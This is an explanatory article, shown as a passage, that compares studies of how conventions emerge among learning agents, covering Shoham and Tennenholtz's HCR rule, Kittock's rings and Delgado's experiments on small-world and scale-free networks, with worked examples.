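# How social conventions emerge among learning agents: the results of Delgado, Sen, Villatoro, Yu, and Lerer and Peysakhovich compared

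## Conventions, coordination games and learning agents

A social convention is a way of acting that members of a group follow because the others do, even though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Driving on the left works just as well in Britain, because drivers on the same road make the same choice. Languages, currencies, greetings and software standards are similar, and many of them took hold before any authority wrote them down.

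Computer scientists study this process with learning agents, which are programs that choose actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust their later choices. The interest is partly practical. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) pointed out that a designer often cannot write all the rules for a system of interacting programs in advance, because the system may change or because working out every rule would take too much computation. The agents then have to reach a convention while they run. Whether they do, and how fast, depends on details that can look minor, such as how much an agent remembers and how often it chooses an action at random. Since 1997 researchers have moved from two-action games to networks, simulated worlds and populations of language models, and their results do not always agree.

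### What makes something a convention

Most later writers start from the philosopher David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) condenses it to "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". People face a coordination problem when they gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. A solution is self-perpetuating when nobody gains by departing from it while the others stay. It is arbitrary when another solution would also have lasted if everyone had adopted it.

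Lewis's full definition has more conditions. Everyone must conform to the regularity, expect everyone else to conform, and have roughly the same preferences as everyone else over the possible combinations of actions. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform if at least all but one do, and would have the same preference about the rival regularity if at least all but one conformed to that instead. These conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

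A simple learning program falls well short of the common-knowledge condition, because it stores a few numbers and has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs. But Ken Binmore and Richard Moore dispute this condition even for people, and Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists. He gave the example of an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. For Burge, the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the situation and its history. Dropping these knowledge requirements leaves a weaker definition that fits both people and programs. A convention is one of several self-sustaining solutions to a coordination problem, and each member follows it because the others do.

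Norms that restrain self-interest differ from conventions. Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* traced norms to three types of situation: Prisoner's Dilemmas, coordination problems and relations of inequality. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −3. People in that position need what Ullmann-Margalit, quoted in Sunstein's *Where Do Norms Come From?*, calls "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions". Sanctions are less necessary in coordination problems because the parties' interests coincide. Sunstein notes that if you go to Penn Station while your friends wait at Grand Central, you might feel stupid, but shame would be a bit excessive.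 Cristina Bicchieri makes the same distinction in *The Rules We Live By*, where she says that conforming to a social norm often conflicts with self-interest, while conforming to a convention does not.

In practice, conventions and norms are not always distinct. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, observe that people regard driving on the wrong side as reckless as well as uncoordinated. Researchers also use the terms differently. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, says that norms coordinate expectations where several equilibria exist, which is the role Lewis gives to conventions, and many computer scientists write "norm" where Lewis would write "convention". The payoffs in a game are therefore a better guide than the term to whether it models a norm or a convention.

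### The matching game

The simplest coordination problem has two players and two actions, A and B. Each player picks without seeing the other's pick. Both gain a point if their picks match and lose one if they differ. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Player plays B | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

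A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. The game has two pure equilibria, both players choosing A and both choosing B, and each is a possible convention. If both choose A, for example, a player who switches alone to B gets −1 instead of +1.

In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. Let q be the probability that the partner plays A. Playing A then yields q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 on average, and playing B yields 1 − 2q. The two are equal only at q = ½. So if both players toss a fair coin, neither can improve by doing anything else, and each earns 0 on average. This mixed equilibrium is unstable. At q = 0.51, A yields 0.02 and B yields −0.02, so a player who responds to the difference moves towards A and makes A still more attractive to the other. The same arithmetic holds in a population that meets at random, with q as the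 share of agents playing A. Learning agents can therefore be expected to move away from an even split, with small chance differences early on deciding the direction.

The payoffs alone give the players no reason to choose one good equilibrium over the other. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument for A is an equally good argument for B. The standard criteria all tie, since both pure equilibria pay 1 to each player and the worst case is −1 for either action. Reasoning about the partner's reasoning does not break the tie, because each player should choose A if the other will, which gives neither a reason to favour A in the first place.

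Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, raised this gap as an objection. If a traffic law already requires driving on the right, she argued, there is no coordination problem left to solve; a real solution would show how people could settle on the same side without the law. Following Thomas Schelling and Lewis, she argued that the solution is salience, some feature that makes one option stand out to everybody. For example, if a phone call drops and you know that the other person has arthritic hands, you call back. Piper also saw that salience needs shared background. Identical programs that start with no preference have no such background, so they have to rely on the record of past encounters to coordinate.

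Some coordination problems reward complementary actions instead of identical ones. *Convention for One* gives the example of dancing, where one partner steps forward as the other steps back. At a narrow crossing, both drivers do best if one goes and the other gives way.

### An agent that learns from its own rewards

An independent learner adjusts its behaviour using only its own observations, actions and rewards. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as ignoring the existence of other agents, whose behaviour enters only through its effect on the surroundings. One very simple rule of this kind, from Shoham and Tennenholtz, is to choose the action that has earned the most so far. The most common alternative is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate, written Q, of what each action pays. In the matching game the agent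 changes the estimate for the action it has just played as follows:

Q(action) ← Q(action) + α × [reward − Q(action)]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent starts with Q(A) = 0.20 and Q(B) = 0.10. It plays A, its partner plays B, and it receives −1. The new estimate for A is 0.20 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.20) = 0.08. Q(B) is still 0.10, which is now higher, so the agent will usually play B next time. One bad encounter reversed the order of the estimates because they were close. If Q(A) had been 0.90, the same encounter would have lowered it only to 0.71, and the agent would have kept playing A.

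Q-learners usually choose the action with the higher estimate, but an agent that always did so might never discover that the other action had become better. They therefore make a certain share of their choices at random, called the exploration rate, ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, half of the random choices are the preferred action, so the agent departs from its preference in 5% of plays. In a group where every agent prefers A, two partners therefore match only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and the average payoff is 0.81 instead of 1. Programmers often start with a high rate and lower it as learning proceeds.

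### When every partner is learning too

An agent learning alone in a stable environment can, with enough trials, find out the average payoff of each action. When its partners are also learning, those payoffs keep changing. If 60% of an agent's partners play A this week, the average payoff of A is 0.2. If 40% play it next week, the average falls to −0.2, and the agent's estimates are out of date. Specialists call this non-stationarity. The agent also contributes to it, since its partners learn from its choices.

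Two Q-learners can get stuck this way even in the matching game. If the first has the estimates above, 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, and the second has the reverse, they play A and B and both lose a point. Each now prefers the other action, so they play B and A and lose again. As long as neither picks at random, their estimates remain mirror images and they never match. Exploration breaks the loop, which is a second reason to include it.

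Few mathematical results guarantee convergence for learning agents in coordination games. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), researchers have shown that fully independent Q-learning reaches Nash equilibria only in two kinds of two-player game, those where one player's gain is the other's loss and partnership games, where the players' interests coincide. The matching game with two agents is a partnership game, but with a population of a hundred it is neither kind. According to the paper, there are no known convergence results for games with many players.

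Giving agents more information helps them converge but does not guarantee it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports experiments by Hu and Wellman on a small grid game in which independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q, a method that uses the other players' rewards to compute an equilibrium, converged in all of them. That game had a unique equilibrium solution, and in a game with three, convergence fell to between 68% and 90% of trials. When there are several equilibria, agents can base their updates on different ones and fail to converge. Every convention problem has several equilibria by definition, which is a large part of why the field relies on simulation.

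### Who meets whom

In the simplest set-up any agent may meet any other. Real encounters are patchier, and researchers represent them with a network in which a link between two agents means that they can interact. Four shapes recur:

- In a complete network every agent has a link to every other, like guests at a dinner small enough for everyone to talk to everyone.
- In a ring lattice the agents stand in a circle and deal only with their nearest neighbours on either side.
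- A small-world network resembles a ring lattice with a few long-distance links thrown across it: a set of villages, some of whose residents have a cousin far away.
- In a scale-free network a few hubs have very many links and most agents have few, as on a map of airline routes.

The diameter of a network is the number of links on the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of agents. In a complete network it is 1. If 1,000 agents are arranged in a ring and each is linked to the five nearest on each side, the diameter is 100, because the agent directly opposite is 500 places away and each link spans at most five. Adding a modest number of shortcuts reduces the diameter to a small fraction of that while leaving most neighbourhoods unchanged. Hubs have a similar effect because many short paths run through them.

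Network shape also affects conventions among people. Hawkins and colleagues describe a large experiment in which participants earned a bonus when they and a partner typed the same name for a face. When anyone could be paired with anyone, the whole population converged on one name. On networks with local structure, the population tended to stay split, with different regions using different names. Members of each region already coordinated well with one another, so most had little reason to change.

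### Games that unfold over many steps

A payoff table describes a single simultaneous choice. Driving, or fetching things together in a warehouse, involves many choices, and earlier ones change the circumstances of later ones. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, represents such situations as a series of states. In each state, every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state, and the agents then choose again. The repeated matching game is the special case with only one state.

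Albrecht and colleagues work through an example on an 11-by-11 grid. Two agents start in the top corners, with two items near the centre. Either agent can collect the light item alone, but collecting the heavy one requires both. The state consists of the agents' positions and which items remain. Two independent Q-learners eventually found the best plan, which takes 13 steps. The right-hand agent walks straight to the heavy item and waits, while the other collects the light one on its way there. The independent learners also learned faster than a central controller choosing for both agents, which had to try 36 pairs of actions in each state, while each independent learner had only six actions to try.

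Waiting beside the heavy item earns nothing at the time, so the learner needs a way to credit an action for the rewards it leads to. Q-learning takes the best estimate available in the next state, multiplies it by a discount factor γ, and adds it to the immediate reward. Suppose an action has an estimate of 0.20 and earns 0, but leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 0.60. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.20 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.54 − 0.20) = 0.234. Over many repetitions, the value of collecting the item spreads back to the steps that made it possible.

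A convention in such a game is a pattern across many states, such as a settled division of roles that would also have worked in reverse. The agents may also see only part of the state. A robot on a football field may see where everyone stands but has to infer from the ball's movement that another robot meant to pass.

Agents that can adjust to each other as they move may also not need a convention. Pedestrians, for example, mostly work out on the spot how to get past one another. In an experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, pairs of people steered towards two targets, one worth more than the other, and earned nothing if they chose the same one. When the targets paid 1 and 2 cents and players could see each other and change course, they relied on adjusting to each other from moment to moment. When the targets paid 1 and 4 cents, pairs who could change course formed more stable conventions,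 such as taking turns, than pairs who had to commit at the start. Smooth coordination in a simulated world is therefore weak evidence that the agents share a convention.

### What to ask of each experiment

The claim that a convention emerged can mean rather different things in different experiments, depending largely on who meets whom, what agents observe and how they learn. Agents may meet random strangers, fixed neighbours on a ring, or one regular partner. Some observe only their own reward, while others see a partner's action or the actions of all their neighbours at once. Their learning rules differ particularly in how quickly old experience loses its weight and whether exploration ever stops.

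It is not obvious what should count as agreement. Suppose 100 agents all prefer A and explore at a rate of 0.1, so that each plays A with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them play A in the same round is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so a researcher who required unanimous play would almost never detect a convention that every agent had learned. A threshold of 90% avoids this problem, but it can be met while a tenth of the population has settled quite stably on B.

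## Shoham and Tennenholtz: repeating the action that has paid best

Much of the later research on conventions among learning agents uses a model that Shoham and Tennenholtz developed in the 1990s. In 1992 they compared several rules that agents could use to settle on a common action. Their 1997 paper focused on one of these rules, the highest cumulative reward rule (HCR), because it was simple and had done well in earlier experiments.

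### A convention as a restriction to one action

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a restriction on the actions open to agents, and a convention as a social law that leaves only one action. A speed limit, for example, is a social law, and "everyone drives on the right" is also a convention. They call a law rational if it improves on what the agents could otherwise count on. One measure of this is the maximin value, the highest payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the matching game, this value is −1 without a convention. It rises to 1 if everyone has to play A or everyone has to play B, so both conventions are rational.

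This definition is broader than Lewis's because it does not require the restriction to be self-sustaining. In their Prisoner's Dilemma an agent can guarantee itself only −2, by defecting. If everyone has to cooperate, each gets 1. "Always cooperate" therefore counts as a rational convention, although any single agent would gain by breaking it.

### Random encounters between strangers

In the model, n agents repeatedly play a two-player game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents play it once, with every pair equally likely. An agent may base its choices only on its own past actions and payoffs. Its rule for choosing may not refer to particular partners or to actions by name, which excludes the trivial solution of telling everyone to play A.

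Shoham and Tennenholtz explain the restriction with an example about factory robots. After five years in service, the robots have to assemble new parts using one of two attachment widgets. Either widget works, but two robots that use different ones face a high conversion cost when they join their parts. The designer programmed the robots before the widgets existed, and so could not have told them which one to use, only how to respond to the payoffs they received.

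### The HCR rule, worked by hand

After each encounter, an agent using HCR does the following:

1. It records the action it played and the payoff.
2. It adds up what A has earned within its memory, and does the same for B. An action it has not played in that time has a total of 0.
3. If the other action has a strictly higher total than its current one, it switches. Otherwise, including when the totals tie, it keeps its current action.

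The shortest memory in common use is one past play plus the current one, the setting that Delgado (2002), in *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks*, adopted. Suppose an agent's last encounter was a match on A, so that it remembers +1 for A. It then has four more encounters:

| Encounter | Agent plays | Partner plays | Payoff | Total for A | Total for B | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
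| 1 | A | B | −1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | A | B | −1 | −2 | 0 | B |
| 3 | B | A | −1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 4 | B | B | +1 | 0 | 0 | B |

The first mismatch cancels the remembered match and leaves a tie, so the agent stays with A. The second mismatch in a row brings A's total to −2, so the agent switches to B. A single mismatch on B in the third encounter does not make it switch back.

An agent can also tell from its payoff in this game what its partner did. When it meets someone playing B, A's total falls by one point if the agent played A, and B's total rises by one point if it played B. Either way, B gains one point relative to A. HCR therefore has the agent adopt the action that most of its remembered partners played. Shoham and Tennenholtz call that rule External Majority and prove that the two rules are equivalent in the two-action matching game. Since most partners play the majority action,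 a small majority tends to grow.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem applies to social agreement games, Shoham and Tennenholtz's term for symmetric games with two players, two actions and no payoff of zero. At least one of the two matching outcomes must give a positive payoff, and if both do, the payoffs must be equal. A mismatch must give at least one player a negative payoff. The matching game and their Prisoner's Dilemma both meet these conditions.

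The theorem also requires more than four agents, all using HCR, and a memory m that is larger than the number of agents and much larger than any payoff. The agents may start with any actions. Under these conditions:

- For every ε greater than 0 there is a finite number of encounters within which the population reaches a convention with probability greater than 1 − ε.
- Once the population has reached a convention, it never leaves it.
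- The convention pays each agent at least the original maximin value, and if the game has a convention that is rational by that measure, the population reaches a rational one.

The reason a convention lasts is easiest to see in the matching game when each agent remembers only its last m plays. If everyone is playing A, each new observation favours A and replaces an older one that favoured either A or B, so the balance cannot tip towards B. HCR also has no random exploration, so no agent departs from the convention by chance.

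The absence of exploration matters more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two defectors lose 2 points each, which pushes both towards cooperating, and once everyone cooperates nobody tries defecting, even though an agent that did would do better. The result therefore depends on every agent using HCR, whereas in the matching game an agent would have no reason to leave the convention even if it knew all the payoffs.

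### Why the theorem gives no useful waiting time

The theorem guarantees agreement after a finite number of encounters, but that number may be enormous. For the matching game, the proof describes one lucky sequence of meetings. Two agents with the same action meet repeatedly until all the others have forgotten their past encounters. One of the two then meets the other agents in turn, returning to its original partner after each, and they all adopt its action. This sequence is very unlikely on any one attempt, but its probability is above zero, so the chance that it never occurs approaches zero as the run gets longer.

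The proof bounds both the length of the sequence and the odds against it by n raised to a power that grows with n and m. With 100 agents, even a power of 100 gives a bound of 10 to the power of 200. Populations can converge without this particular sequence, and in simulations of the matching game they did so quickly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the same theorem covers, Shoham and Tennenholtz found HCR so slow that it was "useless for most practical applications".

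They also proved that, under any rule based only on an agent's own history, the time to full agreement must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents. An agent that has never played has learned nothing and may have started with the wrong action, so full agreement can't be reached until nearly every agent has played at least once. Each encounter involves two agents, so the chance that a particular agent has not played after T encounters is about e^(−2T/n), and the expected number who have not played is n × e^(−2T/n). This falls to 1 when T = ½ n log n, using the natural logarithm, which is about 230 encounters for 100 agents and 3,450 for 1,000.

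The bound is for full agreement. If 90% is enough, a tenth of the agents may never have played, and the same argument requires only a number of encounters proportional to N. Kaplan (2005), in *Simple models of distributed co-ordination*, gives a separate reason why majority rules take about N log N encounters even to reach 90%. In an evenly split population, chance alone gives one action a lead of about 1/√N after the first N encounters. Each further N encounters roughly squares the ratio of the majority to the minority. With 10,000 agents, the ratio starts at about 1.01 and passes 9 to 1 after eight squarings. With a million agents, it starts at 1.001 and needs twelve. The number of rounds grows with log N, and each round takes N encounters. The squaring slows as the minority shrinks, so this is an estimate for the early part of the process.

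In Kaplan's simulations, too, whether and how quickly the population agreed depended on the rule agents followed. When agents simply copied their last partner, moves from A to B and from B to A were always equally likely. The mix of actions changed at random until everyone happened to agree, which took about N² encounters. When agents instead chose each action with a probability equal to its share of what they had heard, the mix settled after an initial drift and the population never fully agreed.

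### Forgetting helps, waiting does not

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested variants of HCR on the matching game with 100 agents. They ran 4,000 trials for each setting and counted those in which enough agents agreed by a deadline. Agreement became less frequent the longer agents waited between updates, although Shoham and Tennenholtz had thought that some delay might help by preventing agents from reacting to too little information.

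Forgetting helped agents agree in some cases and hindered them in others. When agents kept their full history, more than 85% of them agreed within 800 encounters in 3,010 of the 4,000 trials. When they wiped their memory each time they switched action, the figure rose to 3,298. Wiping it at fixed intervals made agreement less common, and shorter intervals did more harm. But if agents updated less often than about once every 100 encounters, they did better using only what had happened since the last update. Old observations mislead because many of the partners involved have since switched actions.

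The best results came from a moving window covering the last 2n to 3n encounters in the whole population, where n is the number of agents. With a window of 3n, every agent adopted the convention in fewer than 3n log n encounters, which is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. For 100 agents, the best window spans 200 to 300 encounters, but each agent takes part in only one encounter in fifty, so the window includes about four to six of its own plays.

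Urbano, Balsa and colleagues, in *The Importance of Ties in the Efficiency of Convention Emergence*, tested a version of the rule in which a tied agent adopts the action it saw most recently instead of keeping its own, and found that this could greatly speed up agreement. Their agents had either full histories or memories of the best length for the population. If agents had only one past play and the current one to go on, the same change would make them copy their last partner, the slow process that Kaplan described.

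### Counting what other agents do

HCR uses payoffs, but agents can also count the actions they see. Walker and Wooldridge, in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested sixteen rules of this kind with 100 agents searching for food on a 15-by-15 grid. The agents could attack one another for food and had to agree on one of four ways of giving precedence, such as always yielding to an agent on the right. Under the basic rule, simple majority, an agent switched to another strategy when it had seen that strategy more often than its own.

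After about 300 interactions, an average of 75% of agents shared a strategy under that rule. Requiring twice as many sightings before a switch barely changed the average, at 73%, but cut the maximum number of switches by any one agent from nine to five. Under the best rule, which reached 99%, agents that had seen one strategy more than 20 times, and at least twice as often as any other, told nearby agents what they had seen. Some agents switched often under this rule, up to 26 times. The percentages understate how well the rules could do in a stable group, because new agents with no memory and a random strategy replaced those that died.

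Delgado describes simple majority as a rule that uses the neighbours' current states, but Walker and Wooldridge define it by what an agent has seen so far. With two actions, their version is nearly the same as HCR with a full memory. A rule that uses current states differs more from HCR. Suppose an agent plays A and seven of its ten neighbours play B. If it can see them all, it switches at its next update. Under HCR with one remembered play, it has to meet two B-players in a row, and the chance of that in its next two encounters is 49%. Seeing all the neighbours removes sampling error and outdated information, but the agent has to observe much more than it does under HCR.

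### Kittock's rings and the diameter conjecture

In all of Shoham and Tennenholtz's experiments, any agent could meet any other. Kittock (1994), in *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions*, extended their framework by limiting who could meet whom and giving some agents authority over others. In related work on regular networks, Kittock introduced T90, the average time until 90% of agents use the same action, which many later studies also use.

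According to Urbano and colleagues, Kittock's agents used HCR with a memory of one play. T90 grew roughly as N log N on a complete network. Delgado reports that it grew as N³ on ring lattices. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 therefore multiplies the time by about fifteen on a complete network and by a thousand on a ring.

A rough argument gives the same power of N. Neighbours on a ring soon agree, which leaves blocks of A next to blocks of B. Agents inside a block meet only partners who agree with them, so change happens only at the borders, and a border is about as likely to move one way as the other. A border drifting at random needs about N² moves to cover a distance comparable to the ring. The program picks only one pair at a time, so each move takes on the order of N encounters, which makes the total on the order of N³ encounters.

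Kittock conjectured that the speed of agreement depends essentially on the network's diameter, which is 1 in a complete network and grows in proportion to N on a ring lattice. The simulations fit this, but Delgado noted that no one had yet justified the exact relation between diameter and T90 mathematically. The two networks differ in other ways too, such as how many neighbours each agent has. The convergence theorem does not settle what happens on a ring, because its proof has one agent meet all the others and it assumes a longer memory than Kittock's. Villatoro and colleagues later found networks on which the agents did not reach full agreement.

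The conjecture also concerns a choice between equally good conventions. By contrast, Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, studied a game in which one convention is the better bet for an agent unsure of what its partner will do. Their agents usually chose the best response to their neighbours but sometimes made mistakes. The favoured convention eventually spread everywhere, slowly on highly connected networks and quickly on poorly connected, low-dimensional ones, the reverse of Kittock's pattern. On a ring, a few neighbours who adopt the favoured convention can sustain one another and spread it outward, whereas in a highly connected network most of their partners still follow the old one.

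## Delgado: how network shape changes the speed of agreement

Kittock had compared rings with complete networks, but few real groups resemble either. On the web, for example, most pages have a handful of links and a few have an enormous number. Delgado therefore measured how quickly agents reach agreement in small-world and scale-free networks, which have some of this irregularity. Both produced agreement far faster than rings did, and scale-free networks were almost as fast as complete ones despite having a tiny fraction of the links.

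### The 2002 experiments

Every simulation began with N agents, each equally likely to start with A or B. The program updated one randomly chosen agent at a time. Walker and Wooldridge had updated all their agents at once, which Delgado thought risky because simultaneous updating can itself create patterns. Delgado measured the speed of agreement with Kittock's T90.

The agents used one of two rules. Under HCR, run with its shortest memory, the chosen agent played the matching game with a random neighbour, and both then applied the rule. Delgado relied on Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem to claim that such a population converges, although these populations do not meet the theorem's conditions.

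Delgado called the second rule generalised simple majority. Here the chosen agent looks at what all its neighbours are currently doing. If x is the share of neighbours playing the other action, the agent switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2β(2x − 1)))

The number β sets how strictly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and as β grows they get closer to always doing what most of their neighbours do. Delgado used β = 10, so an agent with 12 neighbours switches with probability 97% if seven of them disagree with it, 50% if six do and 3% if five do.

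The article prints this formula without the minus sign in the exponent. As printed, it makes agents avoid the majority, so an agent surrounded by A players would almost always switch away from A. Delgado's later equation for the whole population has the correct sign, which suggests a misprint and not a fault in the simulations.

Delgado grew the scale-free networks with a procedure in which new links tend to attach to agents that already have many. In the main version, the number of agents with k links falls roughly as k to the power −2.5, so agents with 20 links are nearly six times as common as agents with 40. Links among Internet service providers have about the same distribution. The small-world networks began as ring lattices, and the program then moved one end of each link, with probability 0.1, to a random agent. Delgado ran each setting 25 times and averaged the results. In the measurements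 of T90 against population size, the largest rings had 1,000 agents, while the largest complete and scale-free networks had 50,000 under HCR and 100,000 under the majority rule.

### Thirteen times longer, or a thousand

The growth rates fell into two groups, with rings in one and all the other networks in the other:

| Network | Rule | Steps to T90 grow as | Steps, from 1,000 to 10,000 agents | Updates per agent |
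|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | HCR or majority | N³ | × 1,000 | × 100 |
| Small-world, scale-free, complete | HCR | N log N | × 13.3 | × 1.33 |
| Small-world, scale-free, complete | Majority | N | × 10 | × 1 |

A simulation that takes a minute with 1,000 agents would take about 13 minutes with 10,000 agents on a scale-free network under HCR, but almost 17 hours on a ring. The ring figure is an extrapolation, since Delgado measured T90 only on rings of up to 1,000 agents.

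The last column better reflects how long each agent waits, because a larger population needs more steps just to give everyone a turn. Under HCR each step involves two agents, so each agent has an average of 2T/N encounters in T steps. When the population grows tenfold, an agent needs only a third more encounters on a scale-free network, but a hundred times as many on a ring. Under the majority rule, the number of updates per agent grew noticeably only on rings.

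Krapivsky and Redner, in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, found matching rates for a related rule, in which three agents at a time adopt the action most of them hold. They calculated that full agreement among N agents takes time proportional to log N if any three can meet, and in their simulations on a line the time grew in proportion to N². They measured time in updates per agent, so these rates correspond to N log N and N³ single steps. The exponent fell from 2 on a line to 1.23 on a two-dimensional grid, where paths are shorter, and to 0.72 on a three-dimensional grid.

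Networks with the same growth rate can still differ in speed by a constant factor. Small-world networks were slower than scale-free ones at every size, while scale-free networks were nearly as fast as complete ones. For 10,000 agents, a complete network has about 50 million links, while a scale-free network with an average of 12 links per agent has 60,000. If each link takes resources to maintain, as a communication channel does, the near match between scale-free and complete networks is the most useful result in the paper.

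Delgado reports an average of about 12 links per agent for every network except the complete one, but the paper's definition of a ring lattice implies 24 for the rings, because K = 12 links each agent to the 12 nearest agents on each side. *Efficiency of the Emergence of Consensus in Complex Networks* (Urbano, Balsa and colleagues, 2009) uses the same definition and gives the number of neighbours as 2K. The small-world networks started from this lattice, so they would also have had 24. Either the simulations used six neighbours on each side, or the rings and small-world networks had twice as many links as the scale-free ones. The second possibility would strengthen Delgado's conclusion, because extra links shorten paths and should have sped up agreement on the rings, which were still the slowest.

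### A mean-field account of the majority rule

Delgado gave a mean-field argument for the majority rule, not a theorem. Mean-field arguments come from physics, and here the method replaces each agent's actual neighbours with the population average. Let ρ be the share of agents playing A. The argument assumes that exactly a share ρ of each agent's neighbours play A. This is true of a complete network and roughly true of a random one, but false on a ring, where neighbours tend to agree.

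Let f(ρ) be the probability that a B player switches to A when its turn comes. By the switching formula, an A player then switches to B with probability f(1 − ρ), which equals 1 − f(ρ). If one unit of time gives each agent an average of one update, the share of A players changes at the rate

dρ/dt = (1 − ρ) × f(ρ) − ρ × [1 − f(ρ)] = f(ρ) − ρ

The first term counts B players who join A, and the second counts A players who leave. The result is easier to read in terms of A's lead, m = 2ρ − 1, which is 0 at an even split and 1 when everyone plays A. Since f(ρ) equals [1 + tanh(βm)] / 2, where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, the equation becomes

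dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

The population stops changing when m = tanh(βm). When β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split, m = 0, because agents choose too erratically to sustain a majority. When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two stable solutions appear, one with most agents playing A and the other with most playing B. The action with a small lead at the start should win.

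Delgado concluded that the population ends in complete agreement for every β above 1. This is only approximately right, because tanh never reaches 1. At β = 1.1 the equation settles with about 75% of agents on the majority action, so the population would never reach T90. At β = 1.5 about 93% agree, and at β = 2 about 98%. At the value Delgado used, β = 10, the minority is about two agents in a billion, so the error makes no difference to the simulations.

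The equation also suggests why the majority rule is faster than HCR on a complete network. An agent that sees everyone can respond to a lead of a few votes. Castellano, Loreto and colleagues solved the version without randomness, in which agents always follow the majority, in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*. The minority's share shrinks as e^(−t), where t is the number of updates per agent, so going from just under 50% to 10% takes ln 5 ≈ 1.6 updates per agent, whatever the population size. At β = 10 the early lead needs a little time to grow, but according to the mean-field equation, going from 1,000 agents to 100,000 adds only about a quarter of an update per agent, which would be hard to see in Delgado's plots.

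The mean-field assumption is much less safe on sparse networks. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, in *Zero temperature Glauber dynamics on complex networks*, simulated the rule without randomness on scale-free networks that started from an even split. Soon after the start, nearly every A player had mostly A neighbours and nearly every B player mostly B neighbours, although the method assumes that both have the same mix of neighbours. The population formed two large, intertwined groups. Usually one group eventually took over, but in some runs both remained permanently. Among large networks, such runs were more common the larger the network. Even in the runs that did reach agreement, the time per agent rose as a power of N, and in well-connected networks the exponent was so small that the growth was easy to mistake for logarithmic.

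These results cast some doubt on Delgado's claim that T90 grows only in proportion to N on complex networks under the majority rule. They do not refute it, because at β = 10 an agent sometimes goes against a narrow majority of its neighbours, and such moves may help a population reach agreement when it would otherwise get stuck. Delgado also reported average times for every kind of network without mentioning any runs that failed.

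### Short paths or loose neighbourhoods

Delgado attributed the difference between rings and the other networks to their diameters, as Kittock had conjectured. The diameters of small-world and scale-free networks grow only as the logarithm of the number of agents, far more slowly than a ring's. With 10,000 agents and 12 links each, the most distant agents on a ring are 834 links apart. If the links are random, a typical pair is about four links apart.

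Small-world networks also have high clustering, which means that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. To test whether clustering mattered, Delgado randomly rewired between 5% and 90% of the links in ring lattices of 10,000 agents. At 5% the networks combined high clustering with short paths, and at 90% they were almost completely random. T90 fell as the rewired share rose, under both HCR and the majority rule, with no distinct effect in the small-world range. Delgado concluded that randomness speeds up agreement because it shortens paths, and that the small-world property itself seems to have no effect.

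The experiment counts against the idea that clustering speeds agreement. It is weaker evidence that clustering makes no difference, because rewiring shortens paths and reduces clustering at the same time. Most of the shortening comes from the first few shortcuts, and the network already has about 3,000 shortcuts when 5% of links are rewired. Clustering falls more gradually, roughly as the cube of the share of links left in place, so it is still at about 86% of its original level at that point and close to zero when 90% of links are rewired. Some of the later fall in T90 may therefore have come from breaking up tight neighbourhoods.

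An experiment with language models has the same difficulty. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Two linked agents each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter from a set of ten, and each lost 50 if they did not. Populations on the four networks with shorter paths ended up with fewer competing letters. Since every agent had the same number of links, the difference must come from how the links were arranged. But the networks with longer paths were generally more clustered too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of path length from that of clustering.

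Diameter alone cannot explain the speed of agreement. A complete network has a diameter of 1 whatever its size, yet the number of encounters each HCR agent needs grows as log N. That number grows at the same rate on scale-free networks, even though their diameter increases with N. On rings, it grows as the square of the diameter. Delgado left the exact relation between diameter and speed as an open problem.

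### Memory and other rules

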